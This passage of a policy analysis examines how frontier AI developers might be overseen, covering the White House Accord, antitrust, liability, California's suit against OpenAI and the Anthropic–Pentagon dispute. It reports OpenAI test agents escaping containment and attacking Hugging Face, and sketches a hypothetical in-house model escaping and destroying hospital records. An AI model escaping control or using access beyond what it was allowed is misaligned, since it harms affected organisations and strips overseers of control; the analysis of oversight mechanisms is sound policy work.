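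When overseers compete, developers may prefer the most lenient one. Ball's design includes safeguards against this, with the government supervising the overseers. Overseers may also be lenient towards developers that pay them. The energy company Enron paid its auditor millions, the auditor signed off its books, and neither firm survived the scandal. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have all participating developers pay into a common fund, so that no company pays its own supervisor directly.

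Opting in would appeal most to a developer with many customers and a high risk of lawsuits. A company that kept its best model in house, or expected to win in court, would have less reason to join. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act in Congress would also use independent verifiers, but companies covered by either bill could not simply decline.

### The Hassabis proposal

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single standards body for the whole industry. The US-led body would vet frontier models before release and be able to slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). The industry would fund it, technical experts would staff it, and the US government would oversee it (ChinaTechNews, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog*, 2026). Hassabis regards the cybersecurity risks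 of current models as an early warning of more dangerous abilities.

His model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules of conduct, inspects firms, fines them and can expel them. Its power comes from the state, though people often describe it as self-regulation. Federal law requires most brokers to belong to a body of this kind, so an expelled broker generally can't go on trading with the public. Congress authorised FINRA's predecessor in 1938, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules.

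An AI body would need a similar law before it could stop a company that disagreed with it. It would also have far fewer members than FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 firms and can expel one without much damage to its budget. The United States has only about five frontier developers, so a body that relied on their fees could lose perhaps a fifth of its income whenever one left. Compulsory membership would also reduce this risk.

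The body would have a large advantage over Ball's competing overseers because developers could not choose a more lenient one. But a mistake in its standards would affect every member at once. And a body that examines models before release could miss one that a company never releases, unless its power to slow the industry also covered internal use.

### The White House Accord

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden executive order that had placed some duties on AI developers. On 2 June 2026 he signed a new order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a White House meeting in August produced another voluntary framework, which the government kept private. Smaller developers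 were unhappy about this. Companies that haven't seen the framework can't follow it, and outsiders can't check whether other companies do.

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The accord is public, and most of its text appears in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). It sets out four layers of controls and audits, and the companies agreed dates for them at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

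| Layer | What each company promised | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
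| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an assessment |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The arrangement resembles how large companies already handle financial controls, and it has some value. A safety team that must report to independent directors is harder for a chief executive to ignore. An outside auditor with good access might find faults that staff had missed or grown used to. The promises also extend slightly beyond the companies most bills target, since Nvidia makes chips rather than leading frontier models.

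But under the Accord, the auditor checks only whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A developer with weak controls that worked as intended would pass. The December dates make this more likely, because each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, and those standards are internal. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards and best practices. These would give auditors a firmer test if they were specific, but the signatories have set no date for producing them.

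The Accord creates no new legal requirements, Mascellino notes, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) describes it as leaving the policing to the companies. The pledges are still voluntary after the December statement, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The wording on the board committee is even softer. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to hold the meeting. A company that missed every date would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. That displeasure might matter to a company that sells to the government, but a president can forgive a favoured company, and the next president might not care about the pledges.

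Supporters of the Accord disagree about what it is for. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' self-policing. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but called it only "a start", and by November he was asking Congress for much more.

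### The unreleased model under the Accord

Suppose the developer from the earlier example has signed the Accord and finishes its model in January 2027. By then it has an internal team and an auditor, and its minimum standards are in place by the end of that month.

The controls apply during training and deployment, but the published text doesn't define deployment. If the developer adopts SB 53's definition, a model that nobody outside the company has used is not deployed, and the Accord doesn't cover most of what follows. Suppose the developer counts internal use instead. In March the model gains access to the whole codebase, and the internal team confirms that the company is recording what the model reads. In early May the company lets the model change experimental code and launch training runs. The Accord's most specific promise is that models will not access technical systems in unintended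 ways, but the company intends this access. An auditor might consider the new permissions reckless and still have to report that the controls were working as designed.

The auditor could still raise the matter with the board committee. Apart from the managers who granted the permissions, only the committee's members would have a clear role in getting those permissions withdrawn. They are company directors, so they are not an external check, and the auditor, who is external, can only assess and report. If the auditor's contract called for one report a year, the committee might not read about the May decision until December, long after the model had begun to direct other AI systems and produce training data for its successor. The published text does not require anyone to tell the government or the public.

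One of Ball's overseers would have more leverage, provided the developer had opted in. It could include a limit on such permissions in its standard of care and refuse to certify a developer that exceeded the limit. The developer would then lose its protection from lawsuits over the products it already sells, which could cost it more than delaying an internal project by a few months. The overseer still couldn't order the developer to withdraw the permissions.

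### Whether voluntary rules harden into law

The Accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. People who defend voluntary rules often point to this kind of progression. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a version of this argument, recommending that a developer first publish who can stop its decisions, then sign a contract that lets an outsider stop them, and that a law finally make the arrangement last. They insist that a contract is no substitute for a law, because it binds only developers who agree to sign it.

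Banking offers a historical example of industry self-policing. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, a private association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread. It published its findings and suspended or expelled banks that failed the examination. Statutory supervision later replaced this system.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also coded the fifty older mechanisms in their survey, from the jury to the flight recorder, by the part of their argument each illustrates. Fourteen concern who inside an organisation can say no, 13 concern who outside it checks the decision, 10 concern whether checking can keep up with events, five illustrate why answers should be public, and eight apply to the whole argument. They conclude that almost every mechanism began as one rule, adopted by one party without waiting for the rest.

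This doesn't establish that voluntary rules usually become law. The list does not record how each mechanism began or whether a legislature later adopted it. The "one party" was often the state. In 1844, for example, the British Parliament required companies to publish accounts, and the American rule on recalling defective cars also began as a law. The list contains mostly mechanisms that lasted and would leave out voluntary codes that companies signed and forgot, so it cannot show how often such codes succeed.

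The voluntary examples are still informative, because several had a sanction from the start. The clearing house could expel a bank. In 2004 leading medical journals announced that they would refuse to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, and in 2007 Congress required registration by law for many trials. Genetic engineers, by contrast, paused some experiments in 1974 and agreed on safety rules at Asilomar, California, the next year. The US government then made its own version of the rules a condition of federal research funding, but Congress never turned them into a general law.

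AI developers published safety frameworks voluntarily, and within a few years California required them by law. Federal policy moved in the opposite direction when Trump replaced Biden's requirements for developers with voluntary reviews. Voluntary rules may also delay legislation. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that if developers publish answers to the researchers' questions, the market will assume the problem has been dealt with. Legislators could wrongly assume the same because of the Accord.

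On this evidence, voluntary rules sometimes become law, but not reliably. They seem more likely to do so when someone can already punish violators, or when a failure has persuaded legislators to act. The Accord has no penalties of its own, but customers, insurers and the companies that rent out computing power could refuse to deal with a developer that broke its promises. The attack on Hugging Face is a failure that could persuade Congress to act, and it has several bills to choose from.

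In October, the administration's AI task force asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk, including "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The task force has 120 days, until about the middle of February 2027, to work out how the government should respond to rapid AI development. The companies should have hired their auditors by then, but the auditors will not be required to have reported anything.

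## Applying laws that already exist: antitrust, liability and company law

The law on competition, negligence, deception, hacking and directors' duties applies to AI companies as it does to airlines and banks. Developers that signed the White House Accord can choose their own auditors, but they have no such choice over who sues them. Governments can also use export controls or refuse to buy from a company, but those are mostly national security tools. Some people think it is enough to apply general law to harmful uses of AI. Others think the root problem is that a few companies control what everyone else needs to build AI, and they want antimonopoly law to address it.

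### Punishing harmful uses or changing the market

Fraud is illegal whether or not it involves a chatbot. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, has argued on similar grounds that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI, not its development. General law covers companies of every size, so applying it doesn't require counting the operations used to train a model. A judge can rule on harm that has already happened, with evidence from both sides, without having to guess which models might be dangerous. General law is also already in force, unlike the bills before Congress.

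Officials who also want new AI laws accept part of this argument. In 2025 the California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, issued two advisories on how the state's existing laws apply to businesses that develop, sell or use AI. But laws about harmful uses apply only when there is a user and a victim, and there may be neither until very late if a company gains power through models it keeps to itself.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. New applications appear daily, but nearly all of them depend on a few companies in the lower layers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which dominate cloud computing. Narechania and Sitaraman expect such companies to overcharge, favour their own products and gain too much influence over politics and information.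 They also suggest that complaints about AI, such as bias and loss of privacy, may partly result from weak competition, since a customer who dislikes how one company handles data has few others to turn to.

### What antitrust law can reach

Merger control is one of the few parts of general law that operates in advance. American companies must notify the government of large acquisitions and usually wait 30 days before completing them. The government can ask a court to block a deal that may substantially lessen competition. But cloud companies have mostly invested in frontier developers without buying them outright. Britain's competition authority spent more than a year reviewing Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It decided in March 2025 that it couldn't open a merger investigation because Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

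The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both competition and consumer law, studied these partnerships. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to answer questions, which it can do without suspecting anyone of an offence. Its staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had obtained equity, shares of revenue and some rights to be consulted or to have exclusive access. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power, raise the cost of switching clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the technology. They did not accuse any of the five companies of breaking the law.

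To win a monopolisation case, the government must prove that a company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept this power by shutting rivals out. No frontier developer used much more than a seventh of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a case based on a developer's share of computing power would probably fail. A developer that left the others behind purely by automating its own research would not break antitrust law, because American law allows a company to win a monopoly with a better product. This is a large gap, because Forethought and 80,000 Hours worry most about this route to dominance.

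### Rules for the market set in advance

Narechania and Sitaraman think rules set in advance would work better than antitrust cases brought afterwards. They reject the idea that AI changes too fast to regulate, because the supply chain has stayed fairly stable while the products have changed. Waiting, they argue, would give the largest companies time to entrench themselves and make strong regulation less likely. They take their remedies from the law on networks and utilities, and from other public policy:

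- Separation: a company that controls one layer may not compete in the next. A 1906 law, for example, stopped American railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. A strict version for AI would prevent Google from both renting out computing power and selling its own frontier models.
- Equal access: a cloud company must serve its partner's rivals on the same terms as its partner, perhaps at regulated prices. Interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to switch.
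- Public options: the state provides a service itself, such as computing power for researchers and small companies.

These remedies suit the cloud layer best, where five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They suit models less well, since open-weight developers have stayed within months of the leaders. Narechania and Sitaraman call open-source development an imperfect substitute for other competition, and anyone who downloads a model still needs access to chips to run it.

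Congress would have to pass new laws to impose most of these rules, so this approach relies more on familiar kinds of law than on laws already in force. It could also conflict with safety, because separation would create more independent competitors, each with a reason to hurry. Equal access to the cloud would not let outsiders see what a developer is doing with an unreleased model. A public option might help a little with that, because auditors and academics could test models on public computers without asking a developer for computing power.

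### Liability and the criminal law

Someone who sues a company for negligence must show that it owed them a duty of care, failed to meet that duty and caused them a loss. Product liability can be stricter, because a manufacturer may have to pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, in a case brought by the mother of a teenager who had died by suicide.

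States can bring such claims too. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026, alleging negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, PPC Land (2026) reports. It seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation, and also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant. Personal liability may change a manager's behaviour more than a fine on the company. By the time California sued in November, Boone writes, at least eight states had cases against OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users.

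The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, can apply even if a developer hasn't released a product. Hugging Face reported the July attack to law enforcement, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring. But the Act punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI told the models to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors would have a much easier case against an executive who ordered a model to break into a competitor's servers. Criminal law therefore covers some deliberate abuses of power by developers better than it covers accidents.

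### California's suit against OpenAI

In its suit against OpenAI of 16 November 2026, California is trying to apply general law to what a developer does inside its laboratory. The suit rests on two claims. Attorney General Bonta alleges under the state's unfair-competition law that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. The complaint alleges that the company deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, broke its policies, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. If Bonta proves this, he won't need to show that the false promises caused the attack.

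The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. The claim can address future conduct as well as past conduct, because a court can order a defendant to end an ongoing nuisance. Bonta wants the judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also seeks the return of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

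The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted only the 80 or so times OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents, each defendant would pay at most about $200,000. Courts can instead count misleading statements, or the people who received them. In a case about pelvic implants, California's courts counted marketing materials and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $302 million. For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order that changed how it tests models would probably matter more than either sum.

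In response to the state's subpoena, OpenAI said how many incidents there had been, but according to the complaint it otherwise handed over little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state can ask a judge to enforce its demands, but that takes time. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

Fifteen states have also jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 14 October the FTC sent legal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. According to the advocacy website *OpenAI Report Card*, the demands cover safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The FTC is investigating whether AI companies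 have put consumers at risk in breach of federal law. It generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, but it can seek an order, and then penalties if the company violates that order.

California's case was three weeks old in early December, so no court had yet ruled on whether dangerous testing of an AI model can be a public nuisance.

### What companies must tell investors

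Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose the risks that matter to investors. If the registration document contains a material falsehood, investors who lose money can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Alphabet and Meta have long been subject to these rules. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and OpenAI is reportedly planning to do so by 2027.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Regulators can also learn about the company's plans from the filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

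But securities law protects people who buy shares. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that Anthropic says little in the filing about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second document on those. Anthropic has to disclose a risk to other people only if it could also hurt the company's value. Investors might welcome a plan to dominate the industry, provided it was legal. Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, because it wants to sound normal.

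### Companies with a public mission

State attorneys general have a stronger power over charities. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in this case means everyone. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could therefore object when OpenAI planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control.

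Delaware began its review in October 2024. Under pressure from both states, OpenAI dropped the original plan and kept the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In October 2025 the two attorneys general agreed not to oppose this version, on conditions. The main ones appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

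- On safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can require precautions, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- OpenAI must give the California attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain major changes, such as a new mission for the business or a change in who controls it. He can hire experts to review major transactions and charge their cost to the nonprofit.
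- Senior staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the business must publish a yearly report on its mission.

The attorney general, unlike the committee, is an external check, and he can take a dispute over the agreement to court in San Francisco.

Experts disagreed at the start about how much the arrangement would achieve. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that it was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role". Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business.

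Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its change of structure, and a jury rejected his $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). During the trial, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally asked for delays to models twice and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain calls this encouraging, but it found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had its own staff. Nobody outside knows whether the committee heard about the escaping agents before the attack. In September OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board, which met a condition of the deal. The other nine directors sit on both boards.

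Among the leading developers, these powers apply only to OpenAI. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that no charity controls. Under Delaware law, shareholders with at least 2% of such a company can sue if its directors neglect the public purpose (once the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough), but members of the public can't. A trust helps to choose Anthropic's board, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary company. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares the three structures and argues that all three companies ultimately settle conflicts in favour of financial interests. The two delays at OpenAI are some evidence against this, though nobody outside the company knows how long they lasted or what they cost.

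### The unreleased model under general law

The table shows when each tool could affect the developer from the earlier example, which keeps its new model in house.

| Tool | Who can use it | Can it act before harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Competition authorities | Yes, if the developer buys another company |
| Monopolisation case | Government, injured rivals | Rarely; the developer must already have shut rivals out |
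| Consumer protection | FTC, state attorneys general | Yes, if the developer misleads the public |
| Public nuisance | State and local governments | Yes, if a court accepts that the danger is serious |
| Negligence and product liability | Injured people, some states | Rarely |
| Computer-crime law | Prosecutors, victims | No, apart from attempts and conspiracies |
| Securities law | Regulators, investors | Disclosure comes before harm, most lawsuits after |
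| Supervision of charities | State attorneys general | Yes, but only for a developer with charitable duties |

In March, when the model gains access to the whole codebase, the company breaks none of these laws. In early May, it lets the model change code and launch training runs. If it has told customers that a person reviews every change its AI makes, and it now drops the review without correcting that statement, an attorney general could sue for deception even though nobody has been hurt. A company that had promised nothing would not face that claim, and in either case the attorney general would need an insider to reveal what had happened. In July, when the model begins producing training data for its successor, most of these laws still do not apply.

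If the developer were OpenAI, its safety committee could step in during May, because it oversees model development as well as release. The attorney general might learn of the new permissions at the next quarterly meeting.

Liability can also influence a developer before anyone sues, because its lawyers might insist on better containment for fear of a later claim. Courts ask whether a reasonable company would have foreseen the harm, so each publicised accident increases a careless company's liability for the next one. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a developer could hardly argue that nobody expected models to escape.

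### Proof, delay and damages too large to pay

Suppose that in August the model escapes and destroys a hospital's records. The hospital would have to prove that this developer's agents did it, but most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. Even the developer may not know at first that its agents were responsible, as happened to OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. If a criminal had instead used a released model to attack the hospital, the developer could also argue that another company's model would have worked just as well.

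Strict liability would spare the hospital from proving that the developer was careless, but the hospital would still have to prove who caused the damage. Europe's new product-liability directive goes further by allowing a court to presume that a product was defective or caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence. The directive expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so it could help injured patients but not the hospital.

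Delay is harder to fix. The US government sued Google for monopolising internet search in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. A judge ruled against Google in August 2024, and in September 2025 ordered it to share some search data and banned exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini AI app. A public-nuisance case that California counties and cities brought against makers of lead paint took almost two decades and ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. Frontier developers are often only months ahead of one another, so a case that took as long as either of these could end long after the contest it concerned was over.

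Defenders of general law can reply that it can produce important results before a final judgment. A judge can order a company to stop the disputed conduct before trial if the state is likely to win and waiting would do serious harm. Negotiation can also work sooner, as when OpenAI abandoned its first restructuring plan within months of Delaware's review. That worked partly because OpenAI wanted something from the attorneys general, and a developer that wants nothing from them has less reason to settle.

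The last problem is that some disasters would cost more than any company has. Suppose a developer's plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected cost to the world is $10 billion. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz. A developer with that much could pay only 1.3% of the damage, so its own expected cost is $131 million. It would lose money by spending $1 billion to prevent the disaster, even though doing so would avoid $10 billion in expected damage.

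Compulsory insurance could narrow this difference, because an insurer would charge careless developers more and might inspect them. American nuclear plants must carry private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared pool. Together these cover about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at roughly that level. Insurance would help least with the largest AI risks, because a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, as Anthropic warned in its IPO filing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

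Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed making developers pay for those risks when a smaller accident reveals them. In the example above, suppose the plan also has a one-in-five chance of causing a minor accident of the same kind. If a court would add $50 billion in punitive damages to the compensation for that accident, the developer would face an expected cost of $10 billion, equal to the risk it imposed on everyone else. The court would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that never happened, and experts disagree widely about those odds. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss. If the minor accident cost $10 million, the award would normally stay below $100 million.

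## The view that state control is the greater danger

Most proposed checks on AI developers would give the government more power over them. Critics of state control think this could create the danger it is meant to prevent. They argue that a company that misuses a powerful model still faces police, prosecutors and soldiers who answer to someone else, whereas a government that decided who may build or use the best models would control both the force and the AI, and no higher authority could make it stop. In 2026, US officials began restricting frontier models without a law written for the purpose, which gave these critics several cases to argue over.

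### What a gatekeeper could become

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made this case when Anderljung and colleagues first proposed licences. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) points out that people can use a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, for almost anything, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A regulator who demands that guarantee has to keep the public away from the model itself and let them use only a narrow, filtered service. Staff at the licensed companies keep full access, so they can retrain the model, study its workings and use it to build a better one.

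If AI becomes extremely powerful, this difference in access could matter more than any difference in wealth. A licensing board would decide who had access, and Howard thought it might become the most powerful group in the world. Ambitious people would look for jobs at the licensed companies or in the departments that supervise them.

Howard considers two possible futures. If progress levels off, licensing is unnecessary but does only moderate harm. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing gives control of it to a few organisations at the worst possible moment. The argument is hard to dismiss because it uses the same forecast as supporters of licensing. Howard would instead regulate risky uses, such as AI in medicine, and protect sensitive equipment, such as machines that print DNA. He would also encourage open models, because he thinks most people with full access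 would use it to build things and defend themselves.

Parts of Howard's 2023 argument have aged badly. He wrote that society had time, and cited an estimate that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. He also argued that using a model can hurt people but developing one cannot. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so a rule about products and customers would have come too late.

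Howard's warning about surveillance has held up better. He argued that a government couldn't enforce limits on training without watching everybody's computers. That isn't true of the newest models, since only a few companies have enough chips to train them. But models that run on a home graphics card have matched frontier models within about a year. A state that wanted to keep last year's dangerous abilities from spreading would have to watch far more than those few companies.

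*Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay by Leicht, explains how a state could keep such control after gaining it. Early modern rulers couldn't stop the printing press from spreading, but frontier AI needs chips, huge data centres and a steady flow of investment, and a government can put pressure on all three. It could also use the best AI to watch for anyone catching up. Leicht expects officials to build up this control without a plot, by reacting to one scare at a time, often with good reason, and keeping some of the new control each time.

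Governments run armies, spy agencies and police forces, so they also have uses for AI that companies don't. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* takes Forethought's earlier argument about people who can refuse orders and applies it to these institutions. During a constitutional crisis in 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders that fully obedient AI systems would have carried out, and probably prevented something worse.

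### A supplier that said no

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Neither side disputes this account, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California gives in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

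In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department.

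Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said would let him compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. At 3:47 p.m. that day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

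The supply-chain label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. No American company had received it before Anthropic, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Two laws allow the label, according to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare. One covers defence contracts, and the other can exclude a supplier from all federal contracts. The government used both, so Anthropic had to challenge the label in two courts.

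In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the ban in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech, had not given it a proper chance to respond before acting, and had exceeded their powers under the defence law. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. It relied on the claim that Anthropic could secretly access its models after delivery. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

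The remaining claim was that officials could not trust a company that criticised them in the press. Lin thought the officials' behaviour did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat, and his department kept negotiating a contract with it afterwards.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on the second designation, refusing to suspend it in April and upholding it by two votes to one on 25 September. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority agreed that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas had raised this concern at a hearing in May. He said AI changes so much in three months that it hardly matters whether the court looks at the current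 model or the next one, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On this view, the Pentagon depends on its supplier's future choices as well as on the version it has already installed.

Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice at that hearing and called the designation a "spectacular overreach". Anthropic's lawyer said the Pentagon had to try something less intrusive first and could stop buying the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In early September the government told the appeals court that Lin's ruling did not help Anthropic there, because the two designations were separate actions under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals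 court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The Pentagon has a serious democratic argument that an elected president should have authority over the military, not an unelected company like Anthropic. A company that could decide which operations the army may use AI for would hold the kind of power that external checks are supposed to limit. Amodei himself said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But the Pentagon could protect its independence by buying from another supplier, as Lin said it was free to do. Forbidding contractors to use Claude in their civilian work adds nothing to that independence, and its main effect is to warn other suppliers not to refuse the Pentagon.

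### From a quiet objection to a worldwide shutdown

The White House tried to control who else could use Anthropic's best model, Mythos Preview, while the Pentagon was trying to cut the company off. In late April officials told Anthropic that they opposed its plan to offer the model to about 70 more organisations, for a total of roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that the officials cited security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

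Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubts that the White House had any legal say in the matter, but notes that Anthropic complied anyway. He also reports that Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, thought blocking this expansion did little harm but set a worrying precedent. Chilson argued that informal decisions can be even worse than formal regulation because they favour companies with good connections. The White House's resistance did not last long, since about 200 firms had access by early June.

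On 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which carries out electronic spying and protects government systems, decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The threshold is classified. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. That part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

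This disclaimer protects developers less than it seems to. It limits only what officials can do under the June order and leaves agencies' powers under other laws untouched. The Commerce Department used one of those other laws ten days later. Another clause in the order prevents anyone from enforcing it against the government in court.

Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards that divert questions about hacking and biology to an older model. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both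 models off for everyone that night.

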